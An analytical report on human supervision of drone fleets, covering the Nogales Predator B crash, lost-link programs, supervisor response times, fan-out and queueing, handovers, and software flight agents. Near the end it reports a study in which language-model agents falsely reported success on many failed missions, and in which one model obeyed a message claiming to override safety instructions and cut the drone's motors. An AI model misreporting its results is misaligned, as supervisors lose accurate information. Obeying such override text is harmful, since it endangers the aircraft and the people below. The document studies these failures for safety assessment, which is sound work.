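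He then switched off the ground transmitter on purpose. The drone was programmed to respond to a lost link by climbing to 15,000 feet and flying a set course until contact returned, but with no engine it could only glide. To save its battery, it had shut down its satellite link and its transponder, the device that shows air traffic controllers an aircraft's identity and height. Nobody declared an emergency, although the drone was sinking out of the airspace reserved for it. It dropped below the reach of the ground radio and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. The recorded data showed that console 2 had been working all along. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised that it had stopped.

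| Safeguard | Kind | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's experience | Person | He had 519 hours on the Predator A, which has no condition lever, and 27 on the Predator B |
| Instructor | Person | CBP's approval for this pilot required one in the station, but the instructor was in another building and the pilot phoned him |
| Lever | Interface | It had two functions, and nothing blocked the switch when the consoles disagreed |
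| Alarm and displays | Interface | One tone served every fault, and the main screen lacked engine data |
| Checklist | Procedure | The pilot skipped it under time pressure |
| Maintenance | Procedure | Consoles had frozen nine times in three months, and staff treated this as routine |
| Stored lost-link program | Software | It could not reopen the fuel valve or restart the engine |

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the lack of an instructor in the station, but most of the 17 recommendations it sent to CBP concern equipment, maintenance and procedures. That emphasis seems right. Pilots need a checklist for a frozen console only in an emergency, when they are most likely to rush, whereas a mechanism that blocks the switch until the levers match works even when the pilot rushes. Designers proposed such a mechanism after the accident, although the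 NTSB could not yet assess it.

The repeated freezes show that a whole organisation can become complacent. Two of the nine happened on the day of the flight, before take-off. Staff swapped the main circuit boards between the consoles, which may simply have moved the fault to the backup, and then launched the drone. The mismatched levers also fit a wider pattern, as Shively and colleagues report several accidents after one control station handed a drone to another with different settings.

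### When the link fails

The program that the Nogales pilot started by cutting the link needed a running engine, which the drone no longer had. Under the program, a drone that never regained contact would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route, and the NTSB found that the planners had given too little thought to what lay below. Pilots also had to update the program's altitude during the flight, and one pilot did not understand that failing to do so could send the drone below its approved airspace.

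Marchbank, in *The unseen hand*, describes a crash in which the pilot made the opposite choice. In August 2021, a US Air Force Global Hawk had been flying for 14 hours when its workstation froze. The drone had a stored program for returning to base, but the pilot left the link connected. The drone arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed north of Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The accident board found that the drone would have descended normally if the pilot had cut the link. Because cutting the link would have helped here but didn't help with the other frozen console, a pilot has to know what the drone will do in each case.

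Shively and colleagues relay anecdotal reports that pilots tired of brief dropouts have set the lost-link timer so long that the lost-link program would not start. They also note that any command may be the last one to get through for a while, so it may be unsafe, for instance, to turn a drone towards rising ground if it will need a second command to turn away.

One failed ground station could cut off many drones at once. If that happened to the delivery service, all 20 drones would start their lost-link programs together, and the supervisor could do little except phone air traffic control. The operating organisation therefore needs to show that the programs are safe without human help, including when all the drones head for the same landing area.

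### The time budget

Even a person who makes no mistakes needs time. A takeover succeeds only if

noticing + deciding + commanding + link delay + manoeuvre < time available

Suppose a delivery drone flying at 20 metres per second and a light aircraft flying at 50 are at the same height, on paths that cross at right angles, and will reach the crossing point together. The distance between them shrinks by √(20² + 50²), or about 54 metres, every second. If the drone's sensor detects the aircraft 2 km away and the alert sounds at once, they are 37 seconds from colliding. At 1.5 km, they are 28 seconds from colliding. Suppose also that the drone escapes by descending 60 metres at 4 metres per second, which takes 15 seconds, and that the link adds a delay of half a second.

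The human part of the total comes from experiments at NASA. With the full warning, pilots in Monk and colleagues' study took 3.1 seconds to notice and decide, and 5.0 seconds to enter the command. Stroeve and colleagues report an average of 17 seconds when pilots follow less urgent guidance and consult air traffic control first. For comparison, the last row assumes onboard software that reacts in one second and needs no link.

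| Response | Time to respond | Total with link and descent | Time to spare at 2 km | Time to spare at 1.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, spoken warning and red symbol | 8.1 s | 23.6 s | 13.5 s | 4.3 s |
| Pilot, caution only | 12.6 s | 28.1 s | 9.0 s | 0.2 s too late |
| Pilot, after consulting air traffic control | 17 s | 32.5 s | 4.6 s | 4.6 s too late |
| Software on board | 1 s | 16 s | 21.1 s | 11.9 s |

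The average pilot escapes in every row of the table at 2 km, but only with the full warning at 1.5 km, so the sensor's range can determine whether a person is a useful safeguard.

Average response times overstate how reliable a pilot is as a last safeguard, though, because the safeguard also has to work when the pilot is slow. Responses to ACAS Xu's last-moment instructions were very fast on average, at 2.8 seconds, but individual responses ranged from under 1 second to over 10. A pilot five seconds slower than average would use up the whole margin at 1.5 km. Simulations of similar systems for crewed aircraft typically assume a fixed delay of 5 seconds for the first instruction, which leaves out the slowest pilots.

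The NASA pilots also knew to expect conflicts. Monk and colleagues put 15 into each 45-minute scenario, or one every three minutes. A delivery supervisor might go months without a serious conflict and would probably respond more slowly, though these experiments don't show by how much.

The supervisor may also be busy. With 60 half-minute requests an hour, a traffic alert has an even chance of arriving during one. If the supervisor finishes the request first, the alert can wait up to 30 seconds, and any wait over 13.5 seconds exceeds the time to spare at 2 km. The response would then be too late for more than a quarter of alerts, even if requests never queued and the supervisor was otherwise as quick as the NASA pilots. Dropping the request immediately works much better, but the supervisor can do that only if the traffic alert is unmistakable, which the alarm at Nogales was not.

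Earlier alerts would be of limited help. Fern points out that they give the pilot a better chance of staying clear but also prompt more unnecessary manoeuvres. Pilots also use up some of the extra time. When an alert indicated that they had between 25 and 75 seconds, they took 18 to 27 seconds on average to send a command, partly because they consulted air traffic control or tried out possible manoeuvres on the display.

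In conflicts like this one, it is better to let software make the escape maneuver and allow the pilot to override it, which ACAS Xu already permits. A person has enough time to handle slower problems. If a drone has four minutes of battery left, a supervisor can finish another request, take 30 seconds to find a landing spot, and still leave the drone plenty of time to get there.

### When people rescue the flight

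Accident reports underrepresent the accidents people prevent, because a flight that someone saves rarely gets a full investigation. A footnote in the NTSB's letter mentions one such flight. In July 2004, the crew of a Coast Guard Altair, a drone very similar to the Predator B, switched control positions and cut off the fuel, much as at Nogales. The engine stopped, but the crew restarted it.

Shively and colleagues argue that people's flexibility and ability to solve problems can contribute a great deal to safety. Software can only carry out responses its designers gave it or it learned in training, and the Predator B's software had no way to restart the engine. Removing human operators would eliminate their errors, but it would also leave nobody to deal with a fault that hadn't been planned for.

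This is a good reason to keep people involved, but a weaker one for making them the last safeguard. The Altair's crew rescued the drone from a problem that switching controls had created. Improvising also takes time and accurate information. The Nogales pilot was apparently in a similar position to the Altair's crew but did not know that the engine had stopped, and the Watchkeeper's crew improvised for a few seconds and destroyed a drone that was flying normally. People seem most likely to save a flight when the problem develops over minutes and the display shows it clearly.

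The NTSB recommended that CBP have a backup pilot, or someone equally able to help, available during flights, and that it provide a way to restart the engine when the aircraft is out of ground radio range.

We can't tell from accident reports how often people save drones compared with how often they lose them. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) recommends that the Federal Aviation Administration require every organisation that flies drones to report, within 30 days, all incidents and malfunctions affecting safety, whether or not the drone crashed. Those reports would include the Altair's restart as well as the crash near Nogales.

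## How many drones one person can supervise

How many drones one person can supervise depends on how much of that person's time each drone takes. Dividing the person's available time by the time each drone takes gives a useful estimate of the maximum, but the real limit can be much lower, or much higher with some designs.

### Fan-out and utilisation

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can effectively control. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as one way to measure how much of a person's attention a robot demands. The usual formula, originally meant for ground robots, is

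fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person takes to restore its performance. The extra 1 is the robot the person is attending to while the others run unattended.

In the delivery service, each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every 20 minutes. Its neglect time is therefore 1,170 seconds, and the fan-out is 1,170 / 30 + 1 = 40.

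Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, leads to the same figure. Utilisation is the share of time that a person is busy:

utilisation = drones × calls per hour × time per call

With 20 drones this comes to 20 × 3 × 30 = 1,800 seconds, or half of every hour. With 40 drones the supervisor is busy all the time. Utilisation is the size of the fleet divided by the fan-out.

Nobody can stay busy 100% of the time for long. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% cap would allow the delivery supervisor 28 drones. Cummings and Mitchell support the 70% figure by citing a 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload, a 1983 book on models of human-machine interaction, and a 2007 study of people supervising autonomous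 vehicles. None of these concerned parcel drones, so 70% is a reasonable warning level for this job but not a measured limit.

The cap also leaves little time for watching the drones. At 20 drones, the supervisor has 30 minutes an hour free of requests, or 90 seconds per drone. At 28 drones, the time per drone falls to 39 seconds.

*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, still describes fan-out as a way to estimate the maximum number of drones one person can control. But neglect time is harder to determine than the formula suggests, because it depends on the person as well as the machine. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) split it into the time a robot can actually manage by itself and the time the person believes it can. They found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. A supervisor who doubts a reliable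 drone will keep checking it, which uses up time that the formula counts as free.

### When all the drones call at once

Both formulas use averages, so they describe an hour in which the requests are spread out. Suppose a weather front reaches the delivery area and all 20 drones need a decision at the same moment. At 30 seconds each, the supervisor needs 10 minutes to handle them all, and the last drone waits 9.5 minutes. A drone with four minutes of battery left would run out of power before getting a decision if it were ninth or later in the queue.

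Utilisation barely reflects the problem. The front increases the supervisor's work from 30 to 40 minutes in the hour, which is 67% utilisation and still under the cap.

The queue would probably last longer than 10 minutes, because drones the supervisor has already helped would start sending their usual requests again. At the normal rate of three an hour, it would take about 14 minutes to clear. With 28 drones, it would take about 24 minutes.

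Even ordinary requests sometimes collide. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 30 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

average wait = utilisation × 30 s / (2 × (1 − utilisation))

The calculated wait is 15 seconds at 50% utilisation and 35 seconds at 70%. Real waits would be somewhat shorter, since a drone that is already waiting doesn't call again. Such delays would matter little for a blocked landing spot, but a great deal for the traffic conflict in the previous section, where the average pilot had 13.5 seconds to spare.

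Designers can raise fan-out by making requests rarer or shorter. Halving either their number or their length raises the delivery service's fan-out from 40 to 80. Making requests rarer does not help with the weather front, because every drone then sends one request, however rarely it normally does. Shorter requests do help, but a command that applies to the whole fleet, such as one that stops all new take-offs, helps much more because it can replace 20 decisions with one.

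### Time lost to waiting

Cummings and Mitchell argued that a capacity formula should include the time drones spend waiting for people. They distinguished waiting while the person works out and sends a solution, waiting in a queue behind other drones, and waiting because the person has not noticed the problem. The formula already counts the time spent on a solution as interaction time, so they added the other two:

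fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the delivery supervisor notices each request 30 seconds late on average, the fan-out falls to 1,170 / 60 + 1, or about 20. This is half the maximum without the delay, and it leaves no room to add drones to the present fleet.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, mostly student officers and serving military personnel, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. None had worked with real drones, though nine had flown aircraft. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven such events and one with 13. The researchers also varied how much the software helped, from a plain table of times to a version that armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed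 it within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting happened because operators failed to notice problems, which accounted for 63% of it in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the researchers' estimates of how many drones one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The most automated version had the smallest drop, so automation reduced the effect of waiting but did not eliminate it.

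One version of the software, which highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule, made performance worse. The people who used it focused so much on adjusting the future schedule that they missed current problems, and long queues built up late in the session. A planning assistant could cause the same problems for supervisors at a delivery company.

Only three people used each version of the software, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems. The revised formula also slightly underestimates how many drones one person can supervise, because it counts some time twice. While a drone waits in a queue, the person is working on another drone, and the formula already includes that work. Lapses of attention don't have this problem, because Cummings and Mitchell counted them only when the person was doing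 nothing else.

### The Oregon State and Wing experiment

Formulas like these led many people to expect that every extra drone adds to a supervisor's workload. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) at Oregon State University tested this in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* with pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company. The pilots used Wing's delivery simulator and normal pilot display at a Wing training centre.

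Wing's drones take orders, fly, deliver and return without help. The pilot mainly watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and can pause the system to stop more drones from taking off. A pilot can also order drones to land immediately, but the researchers left out this rarely used command to isolate how pilots monitor the system and first respond.

Each pilot sat at two screens. One showed Wing's drones and a text weather report, and the other showed crewed aircraft on a map, with a chat window beside it. The simulated area around Dallas and Fort Worth measured 37 by 20 miles, larger than the pilots were used to. Seven pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings. The remaining six had supervised drones for about three years on average.

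Every pilot completed two 60-minute trials on the same day. In the first, three pilots had 10 launch sites and three had 24, with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air. In the second, all six had 24 launch sites and a target of 80 to 100 drones, but the simulator produced an average of 76. It produced about 90 in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

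Each trial had six ten-minute parts in a fixed order. Quiet periods alternated with the appearance of one crewed aircraft, then two, and finally a weather report bad enough that the pilot should pause deliveries. The aircraft stayed far enough away that the correct response was to watch them and keep flying.

The pilots wore eye-tracking glasses, a microphone, muscle sensors on their forearms and a chest strap that recorded heart rate and breathing. An algorithm turned these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100. Scores below 20 counted as underload and scores of 60 or more as overload. In each part, the pilots also rated their own workload twice and answered three questions about their situation awareness, such as which aircraft was flying most erratically or whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes.

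| Trial | Drones in the air (average) | Pilots | Workload from sensors | Pilots' own ratings, rescaled to 100 | Awareness answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 launch sites | 27 | 3 | 28.5 | 24.0 | 92.6% |
| First, 24 launch sites | 31 | 3 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 92.6% |
| Second, 24 launch sites | 76 | 6 | 29.2 | 18.4 | 96.3% |

Neither the number of launch sites nor the number of drones significantly affected overall workload, and the averages stayed well below overload. Workload-modelling software had predicted a score of about 92 for the second trial. A single crewed aircraft raised measured workload slightly, by about the same amount for every fleet size. When two crewed aircraft appeared, workload rose with the number of drones, but the effect was tiny.

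The eye tracking suggests why the number of drones mattered so little. In the second trial, pilots spent about 60% of their viewing time on the map of crewed aircraft and only 18% on the display of Wing's own drones. The map of crewed aircraft is no busier with 76 drones in the air than with 30. Pilots also clicked and zoomed less often than in the first trial. The drones didn't send them individual requests, and pilots dealt with the weather by pausing all the drones at once.

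Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance.

That conclusion is too broad. The result applies only to drones that never ask for individual help, supervised for a single hour, and several features of the study's design weaken it even under those conditions.

The pilots always supervised the larger fleet second, when they already knew the procedures and roughly what to expect. Several said the start of their first trial felt harder because they didn't know what was coming, and their own ratings dropped between the trials. Practice could have hidden some extra load from the additional drones. Giving half the pilots the larger fleet first would have separated the two effects.

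The sample of six people is also very small. Adams and colleagues calculated that six would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but a smaller one could go unnoticed, and the comparison of launch sites had only three pilots in each group. Still, the averages are so close that a large effect looks unlikely.

The experiment left out some of the pilots' normal work. They did not talk to staff at the launch sites, and no drone developed a fault that needed their attention. Wing supplied the pilots, the simulator and the site, and it benefits commercially if one pilot can supervise more drones. The researchers chose the factors for this phase because they expected them to have little effect.

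The awareness scores overstate how aware the pilots were. For most of each trial, "no" was the right answer to both questions about the near future, so a pilot who had stopped paying attention could have scored well. The bad weather report was a better test of attention. In the first trial, when questioned more than two minutes after the report appeared, four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries. Three of them still had not at the next question, over five minutes after the report. The pilots got seven of the 12 questions about the near future wrong in that part of the first trial. They did much better in the second trial, probably because they had learned to look for the report.

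These pilots' workload was near the bottom of the normal range, which put them at risk of missing things. A button that can pause 76 drones is useful only if the pilot notices a reason to press it. An audible weather alert might have helped more than a smaller fleet.

Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary factors they did expect to matter, including the size of the area, the density of drones in it, and how varied the terrain is. The results do not seem to be public. When Adams spoke about the project in July 2025, she presented the first phase.

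### Why four aircraft can be harder than 76

Another simulation by Adams's group at Oregon State University had different results with far fewer aircraft. The university's October 2025 news story *Drones for disaster response* describes certified pilots who each supervised four large firefighting drones near a simulated wildfire. The pilots gave each drone commands such as take-off, answered radio instructions from the person coordinating the aircraft over the fire, and changed flight paths to avoid other traffic. They managed four drones successfully but performed worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two arrived at once from distant places. The story doesn't give scores or the number of participants, so the size of the decline is unknown.

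*Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study of self-driving cars, suggests that the limit can also be low when people only monitor the vehicles. In its experiment, 24 people monitored three to nine simulated vehicles in a suburban setting.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* compares earlier estimates, which range from two to 12 vehicles per person. Many of the studies behind them combined watching vehicles with helping them. Coventry University, where the team works, gives the paper's conclusion as five vehicles per person. A person supervising cars has to watch a separate street for each one, whereas Wing's pilots watched one map for the whole fleet.

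| Study | Vehicles per person | What the person did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | 4 military drones | Changed plans for individual drones | Waiting cut estimated capacity by 36% to 67% |
| Adams and colleagues | About 30 or 76 delivery drones | Watched traffic and weather, could pause the fleet | No significant change in overall workload |
| Oregon State University | 4 firefighting drones | Commanded each drone, used the radio, avoided traffic | Coped, but did worse when avoiding traffic |
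| *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* | 3 to 9 self-driving cars | Watched only | Recommended limit of five |

The studies fit together if we separate work that grows with the fleet from work that doesn't:

busy time = drones × time per drone + shared time

Shared time covers jobs such as checking the weather, which take about as long for 20 drones as for 80. Fan-out does not include this time. Wing's pilots had almost no work per drone, so the size of the fleet hardly affected their workload. The firefighting pilots had a lot of work per drone, and four drones kept them busy.

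In the delivery service, each drone takes 1.5 minutes of the supervisor's time an hour. The 70% cap allows 42 busy minutes an hour, enough for 28 drones. If watching traffic and weather takes 6 of those minutes regardless of the number of drones, the limit falls to (42 − 6) / 1.5 = 24. If each drone also needs a minute of radio conversation every hour, the limit falls to 14.

The claim that communication requirements affect workload and performance more than the number of drones does has become popular since 2025. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) records Adams arguing this in a talk to a NASA-sponsored group that studies m:N operations, in which m people are jointly responsible for N drones. She also listed the complexity of the environment, the size of the area and the person's role as factors. DroneLife later reported the point about communication as a research finding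 from the meeting, which makes it sound firmer than one speaker's conclusion.

The two Oregon State experiments support the claim only indirectly. The Wing trial removed the pilots' contact with launch sites, so it couldn't measure how communication affects performance. The firefighting trial included a busy radio, but the news story links the drop in performance to avoiding traffic. The effects of communication and fleet size are also hard to separate when each drone adds radio calls, as the fall from 24 drones to 14 shows.

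Radio calls could be a serious obstacle for larger drones that share airspace with airliners. NASA's *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, a 2025 paper from the working group, identifies routine voice contact with air traffic controllers as a potential barrier. It discusses reducing the need for that contact, for example by having controllers approve airspace in advance, and giving one aircraft its own pilot when necessary. The paper does not represent a consensus of the group.

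The number of drones per person varies as widely in practice as in the experiments. At the group's July 2025 meeting, Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said that typical European operations have one person for four drones, and some have one for ten. He also described a light show in which two pilots flew 600 drones, with four observers and a project manager. Light-show drones fly a rehearsed pattern together, so the pilots have few individual decisions to make.

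Part of the working group now counts exceptions, meaning events that need a person, as well as people and drones. According to Aptima, this subgroup has sorted exceptions by seven characteristics and is developing simulations of how they pile up. Military Aerospace's *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (February 2026) reports that these simulations should help companies assess their safety before seeking certification. The results will depend heavily on how often exceptions arrive together. For example, a simulation that treated the weather front as 20 unrelated events would almost never produce the 10-minute queue.

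### Handing drones to another pilot

A supervisor with too much work can pass either the drone in trouble or all the others to a colleague.

For *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff asked 13 experts in 2022 (six pilots, six air traffic controllers and a dispatcher) to talk through 25 scenarios involving large cargo drones. When one drone had a problem, the pilots mostly preferred to keep it and hand over the healthy ones, because a new pilot would need longer to understand a flight that was going wrong. But they said it may be safer to hand over the troubled drone if it is cruising while a healthy one is approaching a crowded airport.

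NASA's Langley Research Center plans to do the opposite in its own multi-drone flights. According to Aptima, Langley's pilots will hand over the "unhealthy" aircraft so one person can concentrate on it. Neither approach has much evidence yet, since Wolter and Davikoff collected opinions and did not test anyone in a simulator.

The better choice probably depends on the size of the fleet. A supervisor with three drones can easily pass on the two healthy ones, but the supervisor in the delivery service would have to pass on 19. A colleague who already had 20 and took all 19 would have 39 drones and be busy 97.5% of the time. To stay under the 70% cap, each colleague could accept only eight, so the handover would need three colleagues with spare capacity. If a weather front caused the trouble, those colleagues would all be busy too.

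If only the troubled drone is handed over, one person can take it, but that person has to be free to concentrate on it. The experts discussed keeping pilots on standby for this and mostly rejected the idea, because paying people to wait undermines the reason for having one pilot supervise several drones. A delivery company would have to decide whether saving the cost of standby pilots is worth more than having somebody available.

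The experts also suggested ways to make handovers easier. Pilots who cover neighbouring areas could sit together, so they already know the local weather and traffic. Software could track each pilot's workload and suggest who should receive a drone, and the chosen pilot could look at the flight before accepting it. The software could also fill in a checklist with the drone's position, speed, clearances and faults, which the pilots would verify. At Nogales, control moved between two consoles with different lever settings, so the checklist should also cover the settings of the control stations.

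Every handover also needs a clear moment when responsibility changes. Wolter and Davikoff's experts could not agree on when legal responsibility should pass from one pilot to the next. Hately told the working group that in some operations, adding a second person had caused confusion because the two roles were poorly defined. A second supervisor can halve the number of requests each person handles, but only if both know which drones are theirs.

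## Software agents that do part of the pilot's work

Instead of hiring a second supervisor, a delivery service could give some of the requests to software. The autopilot already steers the drone. An agent that handles requests works in the outer control loops, where it might choose a new landing spot or turn a person's instruction into a flight plan. Engineers have built such agents in very different ways, and the design largely determines how an agent fails and what anyone can prove about it.

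### A software pilot modelled on human thinking

A cognitive architecture is a general computer model of how the mind works that researchers use to build simulations of particular tasks. ACT-R, one of the best known, has separate modules for vision, movement, memory and current intentions. A central set of if-then rules uses the modules' contents to pick the next step. The US Air Force Research Laboratory used ACT-R to build a "synthetic teammate" that served as the pilot in a simulated drone crew.

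*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a crew of a navigator, a pilot and a photographer who flew 40-minute missions to photograph targets and communicated by text chat. For each target, the navigator told the pilot where to go and what limits applied. The pilot and photographer then agreed on an altitude and airspeed that suited the camera, and afterwards the photographer told the others whether the picture was good. Each message had to arrive in time because the drone kept moving.

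The synthetic pilot took chat messages and flight instrument readings as input and produced typed messages and mouse clicks. One component interpreted messages, another tracked the situation, a third chose the next flying task and a fourth composed replies. The program had 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could handle misspelled messages. It scored 889 over 120 test runs with simple software partners, while the human pilots in one of the group's experiments averaged 767.

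Those test runs left out the hardest part of the job, working with people. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared ten crews whose pilot was the ACT-R program, ten whose pilot was a randomly chosen participant and ten whose pilot was a highly trained researcher. Crews with the synthetic pilot matched crews with a randomly chosen pilot on overall mission score, but they processed targets less efficiently, meaning they spent longer near each target or got fewer good pictures. Crews with the trained researcher did better than both other groups.

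The chat records suggest a reason. Crews with the synthetic pilot messaged in a more rigid pattern and asked for information more often than they offered it, while the human crews mostly offered it before anyone asked. One crew member's habits can change how the others communicate, so an agent that talks at the wrong moments may make its human partners worse at their own jobs. Mission scores matched, but ten crews of each kind are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

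The program's hand-written language rules are now dated, since large language models handle free text much better. The newest agents still have trouble with timing, which is a separate skill.

### Rules that a computer can check exhaustively

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) describes a different kind of agent, the "rational agent", whose reasons for acting are explicit. Programmers write it in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. A belief is a stored statement, such as "an aircraft is approaching head-on", which sensor data can add or remove. A goal is a result the program should bring about, such as a delivered parcel, and an intention is the plan it has selected. The agent takes in beliefs, looks for a plan whose conditions hold, and outputs a command to the autopilot.

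Fisher and colleagues argue that certification sometimes has to consider why software acted as well as what it did. A self-driving car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit stored, or because going faster seems the only way to avoid an accident. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases, but they need different corrections. If the software represents its beliefs and plans explicitly, an investigator can tell which case occurred.

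Engineers can also check an agent's decisions exhaustively with a model checker, a program that explores every state another program can reach and looks for one that breaks a given rule. In 2011, Matt Webster, Fisher and others used this method to check a drone agent against a small part of the UK's rules of the air.

The rule for head-on traffic shows how a check works. When two aircraft approach each other head-on, each must turn right. For the model checker, the rule becomes:

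always (if the agent believes that traffic is head-on, it turns right)

Suppose a delivery drone's agent has only three beliefs that matter, each true or false: the battery is low, traffic is head-on, and the route is blocked. It uses the first plan on this list that applies:

1. If the battery is low, fly to the nearest landing spot.
2. If traffic is head-on, turn right.
3. If the route is blocked, hover and call the supervisor.
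4. Otherwise, follow the route.

The model checker tries all eight combinations of the agent's three beliefs and finds two that break the rule. In both, the battery is low and there is head-on traffic, and the agent heads for the landing spot, which may be to the left. Testing the two conditions separately would not have revealed the violation.

Swapping the first two plans fixes all eight cases but breaks another requirement, that a drone with a low battery eventually lands. The checker examines sequences of events as well as single moments, and it finds a sequence in which new traffic keeps appearing and the drone keeps turning right until its battery is empty. The designer then has to add a plan for that case or state that the proof assumes the traffic will clear.

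The proof covers only the agent's beliefs. If the camera misses one aircraft in 20, the drone won't turn for that one, and the proof will still be valid. The proof also doesn't show that the autopilot completes the turn or that the other pilot turns to the right. Someone must decide what angle counts as "head-on" before a computer can check anything. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into specifications that checking tools could use. They added that a good decision occasionally breaks a rule, such as when a driver briefly uses the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

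Exhaustive checking works best for small programs, because even thirty true-or-false beliefs can be combined in more than a billion ways. A language model has no list of beliefs to check.

### Language models as flight agents

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) report the most detailed measurements of a language-model flight agent in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. In their system, a person types an instruction in plain English, for example to fly a square with 60-metre sides and land. A host program sends this to the language model with descriptions of 98 tools, such as taking off, flying to a point or reading the battery level. The model then calls a tool. A separate server checks the call against limits on altitude and speed, a geofence (a boundary the drone must not cross) and the drone's current state, and either rejects it with a reason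 or passes the command to the autopilot. The result goes back to the model, which calls the next tool until it reports that the mission is finished.

Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,037 trials, all but 27 of them in simulation, and judged success from flight data instead of the model's own report. Of these trials, 123 (12%) failed. That rate combines strong models with small ones that ran on a laptop, and easy missions with deliberately hostile ones, so it does not describe any particular agent. The main campaign tested eleven model configurations from four companies. On six ordinary tasks with the ArduPilot autopilot, eight of the eleven succeeded in at least 90% of trials, and the weakest succeeded in 76%. With PX4, seven reached 90% and the weakest succeeded in 60%. A fixed script with no language model passed all eight missions it could run, so on routine flights the model adds flexibility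 but does not improve reliability.

Results were much more uneven on other tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Hover for about ten seconds | 26 of 110 simulated flights were within two seconds of the target |
| Find the nearest hospital on a map service, fly there and return | 37 of 51 trials passed |
| Supervise a survey lasting over ten minutes | 3 of 9 trials passed |
| Fly 50 km, far beyond the geofence | No drone left the permitted area in 110 trials |
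| Short missions and safety tests with real drones in cages | 25 of 27 trials passed |

The hovering result occurred because the models, with no clock and no tool for waiting, could only let time pass by requesting more data. A similar problem caused the largest group of failures, 20 trials in which a model told the drone to fly somewhere, received confirmation that the drone had accepted the command, and sent the next command before the drone arrived. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a better interface, with a time stamp on every reading and a waiting function in ordinary code.

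For a supervisor, the most worrying failures are those reported as successes. The models reported success in 62 of the 123 failed trials. In 30 of those, the model was repeating an incorrect message from the researchers' server software, which was therefore partly at fault. One model reported that the mission was complete and, in the same message, gave a position 1,209 metres from the launch point. If an agent handled the delivery service's 60 requests an hour and falsely reported success in 6% of them, as in these trials, the supervisor would receive between three and four false reports an hour. The trials were not delivery requests, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a supervisor needs to see flight data next to the agent's report.

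Long missions went better when ordinary software, rather than a language model, kept track of the plan. In one simulated flight of 37.8 minutes, the program that had started the mission disappeared for four minutes while the autopilot kept following its stored waypoints. Language models supervising a similar survey failed in six of nine trials. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that keeps track of the mission should also report on its progress.

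In this system's scored trials, nobody confirmed individual commands. For dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors, the server required a confirmation code, but it sent the code to the language model, which could send it back. One test used a message that claimed to override all safety instructions. In the main campaign, only xAI's Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off obeyed it, cutting the motors in all ten trials. With reasoning switched on, the same model refused all ten times. To protect against a model that obeys such messages, the code would have to go to a person by another route, which Ramos Silva and Burke leave for future work.

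The measured real flights took place in cages, and a safety pilot always held a radio that could override the software. The survey *UAVs Meet Agentic AI*, by Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), describes "agentic" drones as having high autonomy with minimal human supervision, which may be a fair description of the goal but not of these flights.

### Runtime assurance and the geofence

No drone left the permitted area in the 110 geofence trials. The language model declined the order in 48 trials, and the server blocked it in the other 62. The server's check is a simple form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides a complex controller before the controller breaks a safety limit. The developers then need their strongest evidence for the small monitor, because it enforces the limit however badly the language model behaves.

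A more refined monitor can adjust a command instead of refusing it. Suppose a delivery drone must stay out of a circle with a radius of 500 metres around a hospital's helicopter pad. A control barrier function is a number that is positive where the drone is allowed to be, zero on the boundary and negative where it is forbidden. For this circle we can use

h = d² − D²

where d is the drone's distance from the centre and D is 500 metres. The monitor accepts a command only if

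rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α, a positive number, sets how quickly the drone may approach. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all, so a drone that starts outside the circle stays outside. For a drone flying towards the centre, the condition becomes a speed limit:

highest speed towards the centre = α × (d² − D²) / (2d)

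With α set to 0.1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance from the boundary | Highest speed towards the centre |
|---|---|
| 300 m | 24.4 m/s |
| 200 m | 17.1 m/s |
| 100 m | 9.2 m/s |
| 10 m | 1.0 m/s |

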